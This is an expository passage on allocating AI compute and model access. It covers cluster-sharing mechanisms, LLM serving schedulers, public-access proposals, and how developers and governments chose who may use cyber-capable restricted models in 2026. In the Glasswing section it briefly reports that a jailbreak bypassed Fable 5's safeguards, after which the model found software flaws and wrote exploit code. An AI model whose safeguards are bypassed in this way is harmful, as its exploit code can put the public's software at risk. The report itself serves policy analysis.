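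Now apply the mechanism. With the cluster to itself North would produce 500 units, so South's presence costs it 200, and South keeps 300/500 = 60% of its share. South alone would produce 300 units, so North keeps 150/300 = 50%. If South lies, it gets a bigger share but keeps less of it, because North appears to lose more:

- Honest: 60% of 150 units, which is 90.
- Lying: 53% of 167 units, which is 89.

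South no longer has a reason to lie. But North's output has fallen from 300 units to 150 and South's from 150 to 90, and 87.5 of the 200 hours go unused. The university could have given each group half of the day and half of the night. Nobody can manipulate that split either, and North would have produced 250 units and South 150.

The mechanism does better when claimants want different things. If North could use only daytime hours and South only night-time hours, neither would reduce what the other could use, so both would keep their whole shares. An equal split would waste half the cluster. Lou and Luo note that the mechanism always comes within a factor of *e* (about 2.7) of the best possible Nash welfare, which an equal split cannot guarantee when many claimants have different needs.

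The programme could give the withheld hours to outsiders, as Themis does, instead of leaving them idle. Returning the hours to the claimants would give them a reason to lie again.

### Credits that nobody can sell

Hylland's theorem is about a single decision, but the programme allocates cluster time every day. It can therefore make groups give up future hours in exchange for hours today. Elokda and colleagues call such a system a karma economy. Each user has credits that it can't sell or give away. When demand exceeds supply, users bid credits for the resource. The highest bidders get it, and the system redistributes the credits they spend among all users. A group that lets others go first this week has more credits to bid next week.

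Suppose North and South compete for a whole cluster each week. Each group has urgent work one week in four, at random, and the cluster is then worth 10 to it. In other weeks it is worth 1. If the university just asks who has urgent work, both groups always say they do, so it can do no better than choose at random, and each group averages about 1.6 a week. If credits lead both groups to bid high only when their work is urgent, each averages about 2.5, because the same cluster goes to urgent work more often.

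Elokda and colleagues show that, under certain conditions, when every user bids in its own interest, the outcome maximizes the Nash product of the users' long-run utilities. They focus mostly on roads and electricity, and their main example is access to priority lanes on a highway.

A skeptical group might worry that the others will gang up on it. Lin, Fikioris and colleagues, in *Robust Resource Allocation via Competitive Subsidies*, designed a simpler system that guarantees each claimant a minimum whatever the rest do. With three equal claimants and 300 days, it would work like this:

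1. Each claimant starts with 100 credits.
2. Each day, a claimant either requests the machine or doesn't.
3. The programme draws the winner at random from those who asked.
4. If *k* claimants asked, the winner pays (8/3) × k/(k + 1) credits. That is 1.33 credits for a sole applicant, 1.78 when two ask and 2 when all three do.
5. A claimant who runs out of credits can't ask again.

A claimant who requests the machine on the third of days that matter most to it is sure of about 62.5% of what it would get by having the machine on all of those days, provided there are enough days. This holds even if the other two claimants collude against it. No system could guarantee much more than this to a large number of claimants. If each needs the machine on a few random days, some of those days will clash while nobody will need it on others, so the best possible guarantee is about 63%.

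Some of the assumptions fit AI research poorly. Lin and colleagues assume that a day's value to one claimant is independent of its value to the others and of the previous day's value. But groups that submit to the same conference all need the cluster in the same week. Training runs also last for many days, and for jobs that need several consecutive rounds, an earlier credit auction could guarantee only half of the ideal. Finally, if three claimants each ask on a random third of days, nobody asks on 30% of days. A programme would want to fill those days with interruptible, low-priority jobs, but if those jobs are nearly as good as protected ones, nobody will spend credits.

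### Payments, audits and caps

Charging money discourages misstatement more completely than using credits does. The best-known method, the Vickrey–Clarke–Groves mechanism, charges each winner the value that the others lose because it takes part. Suppose only one 800-chip run can go ahead, and it is worth £5 million to the developer and £2 million to the university group. The developer gets the chips and pays £2 million. Its bid affects whether it wins but not what it pays, so it cannot gain by misstating the run's value. Partial Allocation uses much the same idea but has to take the charge from the claimants' compute.

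The university group may have bid £2 million because that is all it has. Payment measures value fairly only if a pound is worth the same to everyone, and public programmes usually exist because it isn't. People also dislike paying for things they regard as shared. Elokda and colleagues recount that William Vickrey proposed congestion pricing for New York's subway in 1952, and that Manhattan began charging drivers only in 2025, at a peak price of $9 instead of the planned $15. The objection to payment is much weaker inside a company, or among companies that can all afford to bid.

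Audits suit measurable facts, such as how fast a job runs. Mo and colleagues have each user submit a representative job, then run it briefly on every type of chip rather than asking the user for its speed. But users can choose a job that hardly benefits from the faster chips.

Measuring the wrong thing can be worse than not measuring at all. Ai2 repeats a story from the DRF paper by Ghodsi and colleagues, in which a search company gave dedicated machines to users who could guarantee high utilization. The users soon began to "sprinkle their code with infinite loops" to raise their utilization.

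Occasional audits also need heavy penalties. The developer's lie under maximin gains it 144 hours. Suppose the programme catches the lie with probability *q*, cuts the developer back to its honest 120 hours and takes a further *F* hours from its later awards. Lying stops paying when *F* is more than

144 × (1 − q)/q.

If audits always catch false reports, a penalty of 144 hours is enough to deter them when the programme audits half of all reports. If it audits one in ten, the penalty has to be 1,296 hours, nearly eleven rounds of honest awards. If excluding a group for that long is unacceptable, the programme has to audit more often.

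The crudest remedy is to let every claimant use up to 220 hours without asking what they need. Claimants then have nothing to misreport, and several of the other rules also give equal hours once everyone lies. Some hours go unused when a claimant has nothing to run, but the programme can lend those out. *No Idle GPUs* (Kafonek and Dorsey, 2026) describes how Runway, which trains video-generation models, reserves a quota for each team, lets other teams borrow what is idle, and interrupts the borrowers when the owner comes back. Utilization rose by more than 20 percentage points.

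Someone still has to decide who borrows spare capacity. NVIDIA describes a case where two teams had the same priority and quota, but one ran job after job on it while the other's job waited in the queue. NVIDIA's solution is to account for past use, much as Slurm's fairshare score does.

Quotas with borrowing are probably the best starting point for a programme like the one with 660 hours, because they need little information. They work badly when claimants' needs vary a lot from month to month, as the evaluation team's would if it had to test a new model before release. In that case, the programme could let groups earn credits for hours they give up in quiet months and use them in busy ones, so that it doesn't have to rely on their claims about what is urgent.

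## Rationing model use among users

Quotas with borrowing suit a cluster that a few research groups share. A company that sells access to a model has far more customers, who send requests without warning and expect an answer almost at once. Its software has to decide many times a second whose request runs next.

### Limits, tiers and queues

The simplest control is a rate limit, which caps how much each customer may use in a given time. Anthropic's *Rate limits* describes a common method, the token bucket. Each customer has an allowance that refills steadily up to a maximum. Requests draw it down, and once it is empty the system rejects further requests until enough has refilled. In early December 2026 these were the standard limits for Claude Fable 5.2, one of Anthropic's newest models:

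| Tier | Monthly spending cap | Input tokens per minute | Output tokens per minute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | $500 | 500,000 | 100,000 |
| Build | $1,000 | 1.5 million | 300,000 |
| Scale | $200,000 | 4 million | 800,000 |

Input tokens are the text a customer sends, and output tokens are the text the model writes. A Scale customer may spend 400 times as much per month as a Start customer, but can use only eight times as many output tokens per minute.

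OpenAI says in its guide to rate limits that the limits help give everyone "fair access", and Anthropic gives much the same reason. But Anthropic also warns that its limits are "not guaranteed minimums". They stop one customer from crowding out the rest without promising any customer a share. Both companies set limits for whole organizations, so a firm with five employees and a firm with 5,000 have the same limit if they are in the same tier.

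Customers can also pay for a better place in the queue. *Towards Fair Resource Sharing in Agentic LLM Serving* (Lee, Hu and colleagues, 2026) surveys what providers sell. The most expensive options are dedicated chips and reserved capacity on shared ones. Priority customers share the machines but wait less. Standard customers get whatever speed the current load allows, and the cheapest services may delay a request for hours.

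Within a tier, many systems serve requests in order of arrival, which can leave short requests waiting behind long ones. *FREESH* (He, Fang and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a server that produces one token per second. Requests for 10, 2 and 1 tokens arrive one second apart. In order of arrival, they finish at 10, 12 and 13 seconds, so the last user waits 11 seconds for one second of work. If the server paused the long request to run the others, they would finish at 3 and 4 seconds and the long one at 13.

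### Three users on one server

Suppose a server can produce 1,000 tokens per second, and three users want 200, 600 and 900. Maximin, applied to tokens, raises all three shares equally until the first user has 200, then splits the remaining tokens equally between the other two, who end up with 400 each. Division in proportion to demand gives the three users about 118, 353 and 529.

Serving requests in order of arrival comes close to the proportional division when the queue is always full, because a user who sends half of the requests gets about half of the service. A user therefore gains by flooding the queue, just as by inflating a request for GPU-hours. If the third user's software doubles its demand to 1,800, that user's proportional share rises to 692 and the first user's falls to 77, while the maximin division stays the same.

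Maximin can account for paid tiers by giving users different weights. If the third user pays for twice the weight of the others, the first user still gets 200, and the other two split the remaining 800 in a 1:2 ratio, getting about 267 and 533.

### The Virtual Token Counter

Sheng, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Fairness in Serving Large Language Models*, built what they believe was the first fair scheduler for language models, the Virtual Token Counter (VTC). It approximates maximin without knowing how long any answer will be, by keeping a running count for each user:

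1. Every user's counter starts at zero.
2. When the server has room for another request, VTC takes the oldest one from the waiting user with the lowest counter.
3. It adds the number of input tokens in that request to the user's counter.
4. While the model writes its answer, VTC adds 2 for each output token, because output costs more to produce.
5. When a user with nothing waiting sends a new request, VTC raises that user's counter to the lowest counter among the users already waiting, unless it is higher already.

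Suppose Ana and Ben are waiting with counters of 50,000 and 51,000, and Clara returns from a week away with 10,000. The last step raises Clara's counter to 50,000, level with Ana's. Without it, Clara's requests would go first until her counter caught up. Users therefore can't save unused service for later, whereas they could in a karma economy. For a paid tier, VTC divides each addition to a user's counter by that user's weight.

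If two users always have requests waiting, the difference in the service they receive with these weights is at most four times the number of tokens that the server can hold in memory, however long this continues. Sheng and colleagues proved that no scheduler that keeps the server busy and never interrupts a request can guarantee a limit lower than half of this one.

The researchers also replayed ten minutes of traffic based on real chats, with 27 clients. The gaps in the table measure how far clients fell behind the best-served client, excluding shortfalls that arose because a client asked for less.

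| Method | Average gap | Largest gap | Tokens per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order of arrival | 434 | 760 | 777 |
| VTC | 252 | 368 | 779 |
| Limit of 20 requests a minute | 196 | 447 | 694 |
| Limit of 5 requests a minute | 84 | 144 | 340 |

The strictest limit achieves the smallest gaps by rejecting work that the server had room for, which cuts total output by more than half. VTC cut the average gap by 42% without reducing output.

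### Are equal tokens equal service?

Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Equinox* that VTC equalizes the wrong thing. A model reads a prompt all at once, which takes a lot of computation, and then writes its answer one token at a time, which depends mostly on memory. Writing accounts for more than 90% of the time a request takes. A user with many short requests and a user with a few long ones can therefore have the same token count but face very different waits and put very different loads on the chips.

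Their scheduler, Equinox, keeps two counters for each user. The first represents the user's experience. For each request it rises by

(input tokens + 4 × output tokens) / (1 + 0.1 × time),

where the time is how long the request has waited plus how long it should take to run. A request with 100 input and 400 output tokens adds 850 to the counter if the whole process takes 10 seconds, but only 340 if it takes 40. A user who has had slow service thus stays nearer the front of the queue.

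The second counter measures machine use and rises by the request's tokens per second multiplied by the fraction of the chip's capacity in use. Equinox serves the user with the lowest combined score, which gives the first counter a weight of 0.7 and the second 0.3. These weights are a policy choice. When Wei and colleagues raised the first counter's weight from 0.5 to 0.9, waits became more equal but the server completed 20% fewer requests.

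Equinox needs these figures before a request runs, so it predicts the length of each answer and estimates the rest from past data. Using separate prediction models for short, medium and long answers cut the average error from 80 tokens to 33.

In one test, one client sent long prompts that needed short answers and another sent short prompts that needed long answers. Compared with VTC, Equinox reduced the largest gap in service by 42% and the average gap by 86%. These gaps were measured in weighted tokens, so Equinox did better even on the kind of measure it was meant to replace. With a single prediction model, however, the average gap was only 9% smaller than VTC's. In other tests, Equinox produced up to 1.3 times as many tokens per second and started answers up to 60% sooner.

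Wei and colleagues also report a 13% improvement in fairness across three serving systems. This is weaker evidence because they calculated it from Equinox's own combined score, which VTC isn't designed to equalize.

### Long requests and long tasks

Servers process many requests together in a batch, and the longest request largely determines how long each step takes. A short request can therefore be slow and expensive just because it shares a batch with a long one. Yao and Zhou (2026), in *Efficiency and Cost Alignment in Batched LLM Serving via Resource-Fair Scheduling*, limit how far apart the requests in a batch may be, counted in tokens already processed. They compared their method with order of arrival and with a rigid rule that starts the longest requests together and admits nothing new until all have finished. In a simulation where every method served the same customers at the same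 prices, the results were:

| Method | Throughput | Cost | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order of arrival | 39.8 | 68.4 | 128.7 |
| Longest requests together | 39.8 | 33.3 | 163.8 |
| Gap of at most 50 tokens | 41.2 | 34.6 | 162.5 |
| Gap of at most 300 tokens | 47.9 | 42.4 | 154.7 |

Both limits gave higher throughput and lower cost than serving requests in order of arrival, so this kind of fairness doesn't have to reduce efficiency. Loosening the limit from 50 tokens to 300 raised throughput by 16% and cost by 23%. In a second simulation, which used the lengths of 2,000 real chats, the method had higher throughput and shorter average delays than order of arrival. The costs in the table depend on the assumption that the longest request sets the cost of the whole batch.

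Yao and Zhou say their notion of fairness concerns resource use within a batch, not equity. A batch could satisfy their limit even if one customer sent every request in it. A provider would also need something like VTC to decide how much service each customer gets.

AI agents create a different problem. A single task can involve hundreds of model calls, each waiting for the previous one, so small delays add up. Lee and colleagues therefore measure the whole task's slowdown, much as Themis does for training jobs, and compare it with the slowdown under equal sharing. Suppose a task needs 10 minutes of model time when it runs alone. If three tasks share one server throughout, it should take 30 minutes. Finishing in 30 minutes gives a score of 1, and finishing in 45 gives 1.5.

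The Duru scheduler gives priority to the tasks that have fallen furthest behind. It cut the 99th-percentile score (higher is worse) by 44% on average, while delivering 92% to 127% of the throughput of the best existing system. Under this measure, a user gains nothing by splitting a task among more agents, because the agents divide the task's share, but a user who starts ten separate tasks still gets ten shares.

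### People outside the queue

All these schedulers divide capacity among users who already have access. If the user who wanted 200 tokens per second can't afford an account, maximin gives the other two 500 each, and the division still counts as perfectly fair under that rule.

In *Access to AI compute is a social justice issue*, the British journalist James O'Malley (2026) writes that he pays $20 a month for ChatGPT, which still sometimes refuses his requests for hours or days. The $100 plan would give him five times as much usage at about the same price per token, but he doesn't feel able to afford it. He worries about what will happen to poorer people if AI becomes as necessary as a smartphone and compute stays expensive.

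People who pay by usage also tend to ration themselves. Donner, in *Is Compute the New Airtime?*, compares AI users to people with prepaid mobile data, who "dip and sip" instead of browsing freely. He says he would use AI much less without a subscription. Such rationing would add to the inequality in AI agents that Sharp and colleagues describe.

In *To Avoid a 'Tokenocracy,' Ensure Popular Access to AI Systems*, the legal scholar Kevin Frazier (2026) calls on Congress to guarantee every American a monthly allowance of tokens, which he calls a "Token Floor". He imagines Maria, who owns a taqueria in Texas. Her landlord, insurer and largest competitor all use AI against her interests, while her free chatbot stops after five exchanges. Under the proposal, the Treasury would buy tokens in bulk and Maria could spend hers with any certified provider. The money could come from a charge on the largest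 AI companies' revenue or from an existing fund that supports broadband access.

His best evidence comes from legal work. Having a lawyer reduces a person's chance of losing a removal case by 35 percentage points, and in one comparison law professors preferred AI answers to their colleagues' answers 75% of the time. But a good written answer is not the same as a lawyer in the courtroom, so these figures don't show that tokens would give Maria the benefits of having a lawyer.

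Frazier contrasts his plan with two others. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has suggested "Universal Basic Compute", which would give every citizen a monthly share of a future OpenAI model. Frazier objects that this would give one company too much control. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, has proposed distributing advanced AI through an auction, which would not guarantee anyone access.

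Help Net Security's *Should AI access be treated as a civil right across generations?* describes another proposal, which would make access to AI a civil right that also protects future generations. It calls for a public network of local machines that store and reuse parts of earlier computations. The forecast that access will otherwise shrink assumes that each mobile user makes 60 AI requests per second at peak times. That rate seems implausible for a person, though perhaps not for software running in the background.

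### Floors, maximin and equal budgets

A small example shows how the rules behind these proposals differ. Three people spend $0, $20 and $100 a month on AI, and a public programme has $60 a month to help them. The table gives the market value of the AI each person ends up with.

| Policy | First person | Second person | Third person |
|---|---|---|---|
| No programme | $0 | $20 | $100 |
| Prices cut by a third | $0 | $30 | $150 |
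| Floor: $20 for everyone | $20 | $40 | $120 |
| Maximin | $40 | $40 | $100 |
| Equal budgets | $60 | $60 | $60 |

A general price cut saves the most money for the users who already spend the most. Regional pricing, which charges less in poorer places, partly avoids this problem, but it helps people with nothing to spend only if the price falls to zero.

Frazier's plan is a floor, because everyone gets an allowance and can buy more. Universal Basic Compute is also a floor, unless the citizens' slices make up the whole supply. The civil-right proposal amounts to a floor of unspecified size. None of these plans follows maximin, under which the $60 would go to the two people who have least. Equal budgets would also require taking $40 of spending power from the third person. An auction would follow the equal-budget rule only if everyone started with the same number of tokens to bid, as on Dworkin's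 island.

The table assumes providers can serve the extra demand at the same price. When chips are scarce, part of the $60 would just push prices up.

The main objection to all these programmes is that the market is already spreading access. Donner notes that Google and Meta build AI into free services, that people can download and run open models themselves, and that Chinese companies such as DeepSeek combine open models with low prices. He cites OpenAI's figure of 800 million users. OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* (September 2026) puts the number at 1.2 billion a week.

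This is a good reply for people who ask a chatbot a few questions a day, but it is less convincing for heavier uses. Counting users gives the same weight to someone who asks one question a week and someone who runs agents all day. Running an open model takes suitable hardware and some skill, and Donner says few people do it. Prices are also not falling everywhere, since Frazier reports that providers have been charging businesses more for tokens.

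A floor set in tokens would also have the problem that Wei and colleagues found in the queue, because the same number of tokens can provide very different amounts of help. An allowance that covers a month of questions might not cover one long agent task. Sen's approach suggests that a better floor would be enough AI to do certain things, such as contest an eviction or translate a business's paperwork. The number of tokens would then change as models and prices do.

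## Choosing who may test or use a restricted model

Access to a dangerous model can hurt people who never applied for it, whereas one group's use of a cluster only makes the other groups wait longer or get less. A model that is good at finding software flaws can help a bank repair its systems or help a thief break into them. In 2025 Anthropic disclosed that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used AI agents to try to break into roughly 30 targets around the world. The agents handled most of the operation themselves, according to Fortune (2026).

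The chance of a leak grows with the number of organizations that have access. If each has an independent one-in-a-thousand chance of leaking the model, the chance of at least one leak is about 5% with 50 organizations and 18% with 200.

### Eight organizations and one dangerous model

Suppose eight organizations want access to a model that finds software flaws. One makes an operating system and would gain 30 units from access, while the other seven would gain 10 each. Every admission adds 2 units of expected harm (the chance of an attack multiplied by the damage) for each of the eight, including the organization admitted. If the model stays closed, no organization gains or loses anything.

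One admission therefore takes 16 units in total from the eight. The utilitarian rule admits only the software company, because admitting it produces a net gain of 14 units (30 − 16), while admitting anyone else would produce a net loss of 6 (10 − 16 = −6).

Maximin admits nobody. Any organization left outside would fall below zero, and admitting all eight would leave seven of them at −6.

Nash bargaining also keeps the model closed if the organizations can't pay one another, since each can refuse a deal that leaves it worse off. Choosing by lottery doesn't change this. If the lottery admits *K* organizations on average, each of the seven expects 2*K* units of harm and needs at least a *K*/5 chance of access to make up for it. Their chances would have to total at least 7*K*/5, but they total only *K*.

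With payments, the eight can admit the software company and share the 14 units equally. The company pays each of the other seven 3.75 units, leaving all eight with a net gain of 1.75 units.

| Rule | Admitted | Software company | Each of the other seven |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian | Software company | +28 | −2 |
| Maximin | Nobody | 0 | 0 |
| Nash without payments | Nobody | 0 | 0 |
| Nash with payments | Software company | +1.75 | +1.75 |

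The deal with payments benefits the eight organizations, but nobody else had a say in it. If the admission also harms seven outsiders by 2 units each, their losses cancel the whole 14-unit gain. If it harms more than seven by that amount, total welfare falls even though the eight still benefit. Bargaining protects only those who take part, so someone has to act for everyone else, in practice the developer or a government.

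The size of the harm matters more than the choice of rule. If better safeguards cut the harm per admission from 2 units to 1, admitting all eight leaves the software company with 22 units and the others with 2 each. The utilitarian rule and maximin both switch to admitting everyone when the harm per admission falls below 1.25 units.

Admitting the software company can also benefit the others. Suppose the harm is still 2 units, but the company's repairs are worth 3 units to each of the seven others, who all run its operating system. Each of them is then 1 unit better off if the company gets access, so the company is admitted even under maximin.

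### From Glasswing to government approval

In early April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws, and decided not to release it generally. Instead, it gave access to the partners in Project Glasswing so they could secure their own software. Anthropic's *Claude Project Glasswing* lists eleven outside launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, and mentions more than 40 other organizations that build or maintain critical software. The software developer Daniel Stenberg, quoted in Gizmodo, called the launch an "amazingly successful marketing stunt", but by June the partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws.

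OpenAI launched its own programme, Daybreak, on May 11 with several levels of access, as Tech Edition's *OpenAI launches Daybreak cybersecurity initiative to rival Anthropic’s Project Glasswing* (2026) describes. The ordinary GPT-5.5 handled general work, vetted defenders could use a version for tasks such as malware analysis, and OpenAI reserved GPT-5.5-Cyber for specialized work under controlled conditions. In an earlier post quoted by CyberScoop, OpenAI argued that it was neither practical nor appropriate "to centrally decide who gets to defend themselves".

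On June 2, Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced that about 150 more organizations in over 15 countries would join the project. The same day, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409. It set up a voluntary framework under which developers give the government their most capable models for up to 30 days before anyone else gets them. The government and the developer then choose "trusted partners" for early access. The law firm A&O Shearman pointed out that the order gives no criteria for choosing these partners.

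A week later Anthropic released two versions of one model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was available to everyone, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went to a few Glasswing partners. On June 12 the US government ordered Anthropic to block all foreign nationals from using either model, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for everyone.

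The order followed a report by Amazon researchers, who had found a jailbreak, a way to bypass Fable 5's safeguards. The model then identified several software flaws and wrote code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says that every other model Anthropic tested, including much weaker ones, could write the same code. Anthropic had an interest in saying so, but some outside experts agreed. Alex Stamos, a former security chief at Facebook, told reporters that almost nobody in the cybersecurity industry saw a factual basis for the order.

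On June 26, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol to only a small group of customers. OpenAI said in *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) that the government had asked for this and that such a process shouldn't become the long-term default. The Trump administration had approved roughly 20 customers, according to AsiaOne's *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (2026). Hours later, Anthropic announced that it could restore Mythos 5 to a group of US organizations, reportedly around 100, according to Engadget's *US government allows Anthropic to redeploy its Mythos and Fable AI models* (2026). The government lifted the remaining controls on June 30, and Fable 5 came back the next day.

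Mythos 5, the more dangerous version, returned before Fable 5, the safer one. This order can make sense because the total risk depends on the number of users as well as the risk from each. Mythos 5 went to about 100 vetted organizations, while Anthropic put the number of people with access to Fable 5 in the hundreds of millions.

In July, CNBC reported in *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026) that the White House was taking over these decisions. One of its unnamed sources said companies would need explicit government approval for each partner. Another said Gold Eagle, a new government clearinghouse for software flaws, would put the White House in charge of approving access. A White House official denied this and said decisions about releases "rest entirely with the companies". The two accounts are closer than they look, because OpenAI agreed to its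 limited release, but two weeks after the government had forced its main competitor to withdraw two models.

The White House finished its framework for testing AI models in August and showed it only to selected companies. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that the framework included limits on staff access, high-security storage and detailed logs during the 30-day review. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reports that the White House had still not published it on September 10.

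Access to models already on sale has become much more open. Since October, Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* has offered three tiers, each with different safeguards:

| Tier | Main uses | Who can apply | Approved users | Target for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense | Incident response, malware analysis, checking flaws | Organizations and individuals | No default limit | 2 days |
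| Red Team | Authorized attacks on an organization's own systems, writing exploits | Organizations | Up to 75 | 2 weeks |
| Specialized | Authorized attacks on critical systems such as power grids | Organizations | Up to 25 | None |

All three tiers include Mythos models, including the newest, Mythos 5.2. Other customers can use Fable 5.2, which is the same underlying model with stronger safeguards. Anthropic says it reviews applications for the top tier together with the US government, and mentions no such review for the other two. As Anthropic describes it, this is much less government control than CNBC's sources expected. But the programme covers models Anthropic has already released, whereas the executive order concerns who gets a model before its release.

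### Evaluators and researchers

Some outsiders want access to a restricted model to test its capabilities and safeguards, and governments get the best terms. Before Fable 5's launch, testers from the US government, Britain's AI Security Institute and several private organizations worked with Anthropic's teams to attack the model's safeguards. They spent thousands of hours in total, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). At the end of June, Anthropic promised US evaluators earlier access to models and safeguards, its technical staff to work alongside them, and a large amount of compute.

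Independent researchers get less access. An individual can apply only for Defense access, must provide a passport or similar document and possibly a live selfie, and normally has to let Anthropic retain data from their use of the model. A university can apply as an organization, but Anthropic's evidence requirements for the Red Team tier describe security firms and the testing teams of companies and governments, so a university laboratory that studies how AI models misbehave doesn't clearly fit. Anthropic did name safety testers in June among its next priorities for Glasswing, and it opened a programme that lets any security researcher report jailbreaks in Fable 5.

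Developers have limited staff time to check each application and help evaluators who get stuck. Anthropic says that Red Team reviews are taking longer than two weeks because of high demand.

Usage credits are scarce too. Anthropic committed up to $100 million in credits to Glasswing and other participants. Split equally among 200 organizations, the full amount would give each $500,000, enough for 4 billion output tokens at the launch price of $125 per million. That is plenty for many tests, but developers run very large searches of their own. OpenAI used the equivalent of more than 700,000 hours on Nvidia A100 chips in an automated search for jailbreaks in GPT-5.6. By comparison, the largest award on the Gateway route to Britain's public AI computers is 10,000 GPU-hours.

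A programme could divide credits and staff time by any of the rules for sharing a cluster. Deep access is harder to share, even with more money, because the access evaluators learn the most from is also the most dangerous to give out. An evaluator who tests only the finished product learns whether the safeguards block a request, but not what the model could do if they failed. Finding that out requires a version with fewer safeguards, and some questions also require access to the model's internal workings or details of its training.

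Evaluators can still be worth admitting before anyone else. In the example of the eight organizations, an outside evaluator could first test the model in a secure facility, which would impose 1 unit of expected harm on each of the eight. If its findings help the developer cut the harm of each later admission from 2 units to 1, all eight can have access. The software company then gains 21 units and the other seven gain 1 each. The total is 28, excluding the evaluator's own benefit, which is twice what the utilitarian rule achieved without the evaluator.

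### Ways of choosing

Anthropic chose its June partners mainly for their defensive value. It looked for organizations whose software would be catastrophic to attack, and estimated that for most of them a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. These partners resemble the software company whose repairs protect everyone else, and that protection is the strongest reason to give anyone access to a dangerous model. It is also urgent, because Anthropic expected many other developers to have models like Mythos within 6 to 12 months, possibly without safeguards. If that is right, keeping the model closed doesn't leave everyone at zero for long.

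A small water company fails the 100-million test, although it may have nobody who could stop an attack. Choosing by need, as maximin suggests, would put it first. But an organization with weak security is also a likely place for a leak, and it may have nobody who can use the model well. Anthropic says the bottleneck is now checking and repairing flaws, not finding them. The water company therefore probably needs repaired software and expert help more than it needs the model.

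Both developers have a way to provide this. Under Anthropic's programme, an approved security firm can use Claude on a customer's behalf, as long as the customer gets only finished work that the firm's staff have reviewed. OpenAI's *Putting frontier cyber models in more trusted hands* (2026) describes a similar arrangement with firms such as Accenture, IBM and CrowdStrike. Need is a good basis for deciding who gets help first, but direct access to the model should depend more on security and skill.

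Published eligibility rules let applicants check their chances and complain if a decision looks wrong. For the Red Team tier, a small security firm without a recognized accreditation needs, among other things, a business registration at least a year old and two testers with certificates in offensive security. It can reapply a week after a refusal. Such rules favour people with the right paperwork, and a criminal could obtain some of it given time. Anthropic therefore keeps some discretion and warns that meeting the listed requirements doesn't guarantee approval. OpenAI asks firms that want to join Daybreak's partner programme to fill in an interest form, then decides whether their work is a good fit.

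If more applicants qualify than the developer can supervise, it could draw lots among them, as UKRI does for some of its computing time. Suppose the harm per admission is 1 unit and the developer can supervise only four of the eight organizations. It admits the software company and draws three of the other seven. Before the draw, each of the seven expects to gain

(3/7) × 10 − 4 ≈ 0.29

units, so all of them have a reason to agree to it. Afterwards, the three winners are 6 units ahead and the four losers are 4 behind. Losing a draw for cluster time leaves a group with nothing, but losing this one leaves it worse off than if nobody had got in. A lottery also treats all the entrants as equally safe, so it makes sense only after a strict security check.

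The last option is to have somebody independent choose. In the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), Mingyan Liu objects that the director of the National Security Agency both sets the standard for which models the executive order covers and decides which ones meet it. She wants NIST, the US standards institute, to publish criteria for trusted partners based on what those partners do, and federally funded research centres, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, to assess how the government evaluates models. These centres don't depend on money from AI developers but do depend on the Department of Defense, so they would be better at resisting pressure from companies than from the government. Liu would still leave the final decision with federal agencies.

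The best way to fill most places is probably to choose applicants by published criteria for security and defensive value, using a lottery only to break ties. Evaluators need separate places because they would rarely win a contest based on how many people their software serves.

### Secrecy, advantage and criticism

The best case for discretion is that trustworthiness is hard to judge and threats change quickly. An official who learns that a firm has hired someone with links to a hostile government should be able to refuse the firm access the next day without first rewriting the rules. Publishing the exact tests for dangerous abilities could also help developers train models to stay just under the threshold.

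But this doesn't justify hiding the whole process. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute accepts that the government may have good reasons to classify its benchmark, but he told The Daily Signal's *SCOOP* (2026) that "there is no good reason to hide how the program works." The June order shows what can go wrong when decisions aren't explained. The government's letter gave no details of its concern, so Anthropic had to work out from other evidence what it was supposed to fix. Anthropic, Amazon, Microsoft and Google have since begun drafting a common scale for jailbreaks. It scores how much a jailbreak adds to existing tools, how many kinds of attack it allows, and how easy it is to find and use. A shared scale would at least give the government and developers a common measure to use when they disagree about a jailbreak.

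Secrecy also helps companies that already have contacts in Washington. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reports that the White House largely left out open-source developers when it previewed its framework. Lori Trahan, a Democratic member of Congress, complained that appointees were deciding "company by company" who got the newest model.

Early access is commercially valuable even when the rules are public. Cisco, CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks, which sell security products, were in both Glasswing and Daybreak. A competitor outside both programmes had to find flaws with weaker tools. The safeguards can add to this advantage, because OpenAI lets partners use its models for customers but doesn't let the customers use the models directly. A hospital that wants the benefit therefore has to hire an approved firm. However, the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026)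 warns that the government may ask partners for sensitive information and a commitment to continued collaboration.

A developer can reduce the advantage by limiting early access to defensive work, keeping the head start short and requiring partners to share what they find. It could also charge commercial partners a fee and spend the money on repairs for people outside the programme. This would roughly resemble the payments that made all eight organizations better off. So far, most of the support has gone to organizations that have access, through Glasswing's $100 million in credits, while Anthropic pledged $4 million in donations to open-source security groups.

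Access can also make people reluctant to criticize the developer. Anthropic can narrow or withdraw access at its sole discretion if it sees activity that violates its policies. The rule is sensible for catching hackers, but an evaluator whose next study depends on the same access may soften an awkward finding. The effect is hard to measure because evaluators who hold back have little reason to admit it. In the clearest case from 2026, access did not prevent criticism. Researchers at Amazon, a Glasswing partner, wrote a report that led to the shutdown of Fable 5. But Amazon is also one of Anthropic's main suppliers of computing power, so it had much less to fear than a small laboratory would. Evaluators would be safer with access for a fixed term, a right to publish once the developer has had time to fix the problem, and an outside body to hear appeals if the developer cuts them off.

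## Dividing the gains between model makers, adapters and countries

Many companies that get access to a model want to sell products built on it. For example, a developer trains a general-purpose model, a medical-software company adapts it to read X-rays, and the two have to agree on how to split the revenue. The split also affects the total revenue, because each company decides how much to invest after it knows its share.

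### A maker and a specialist

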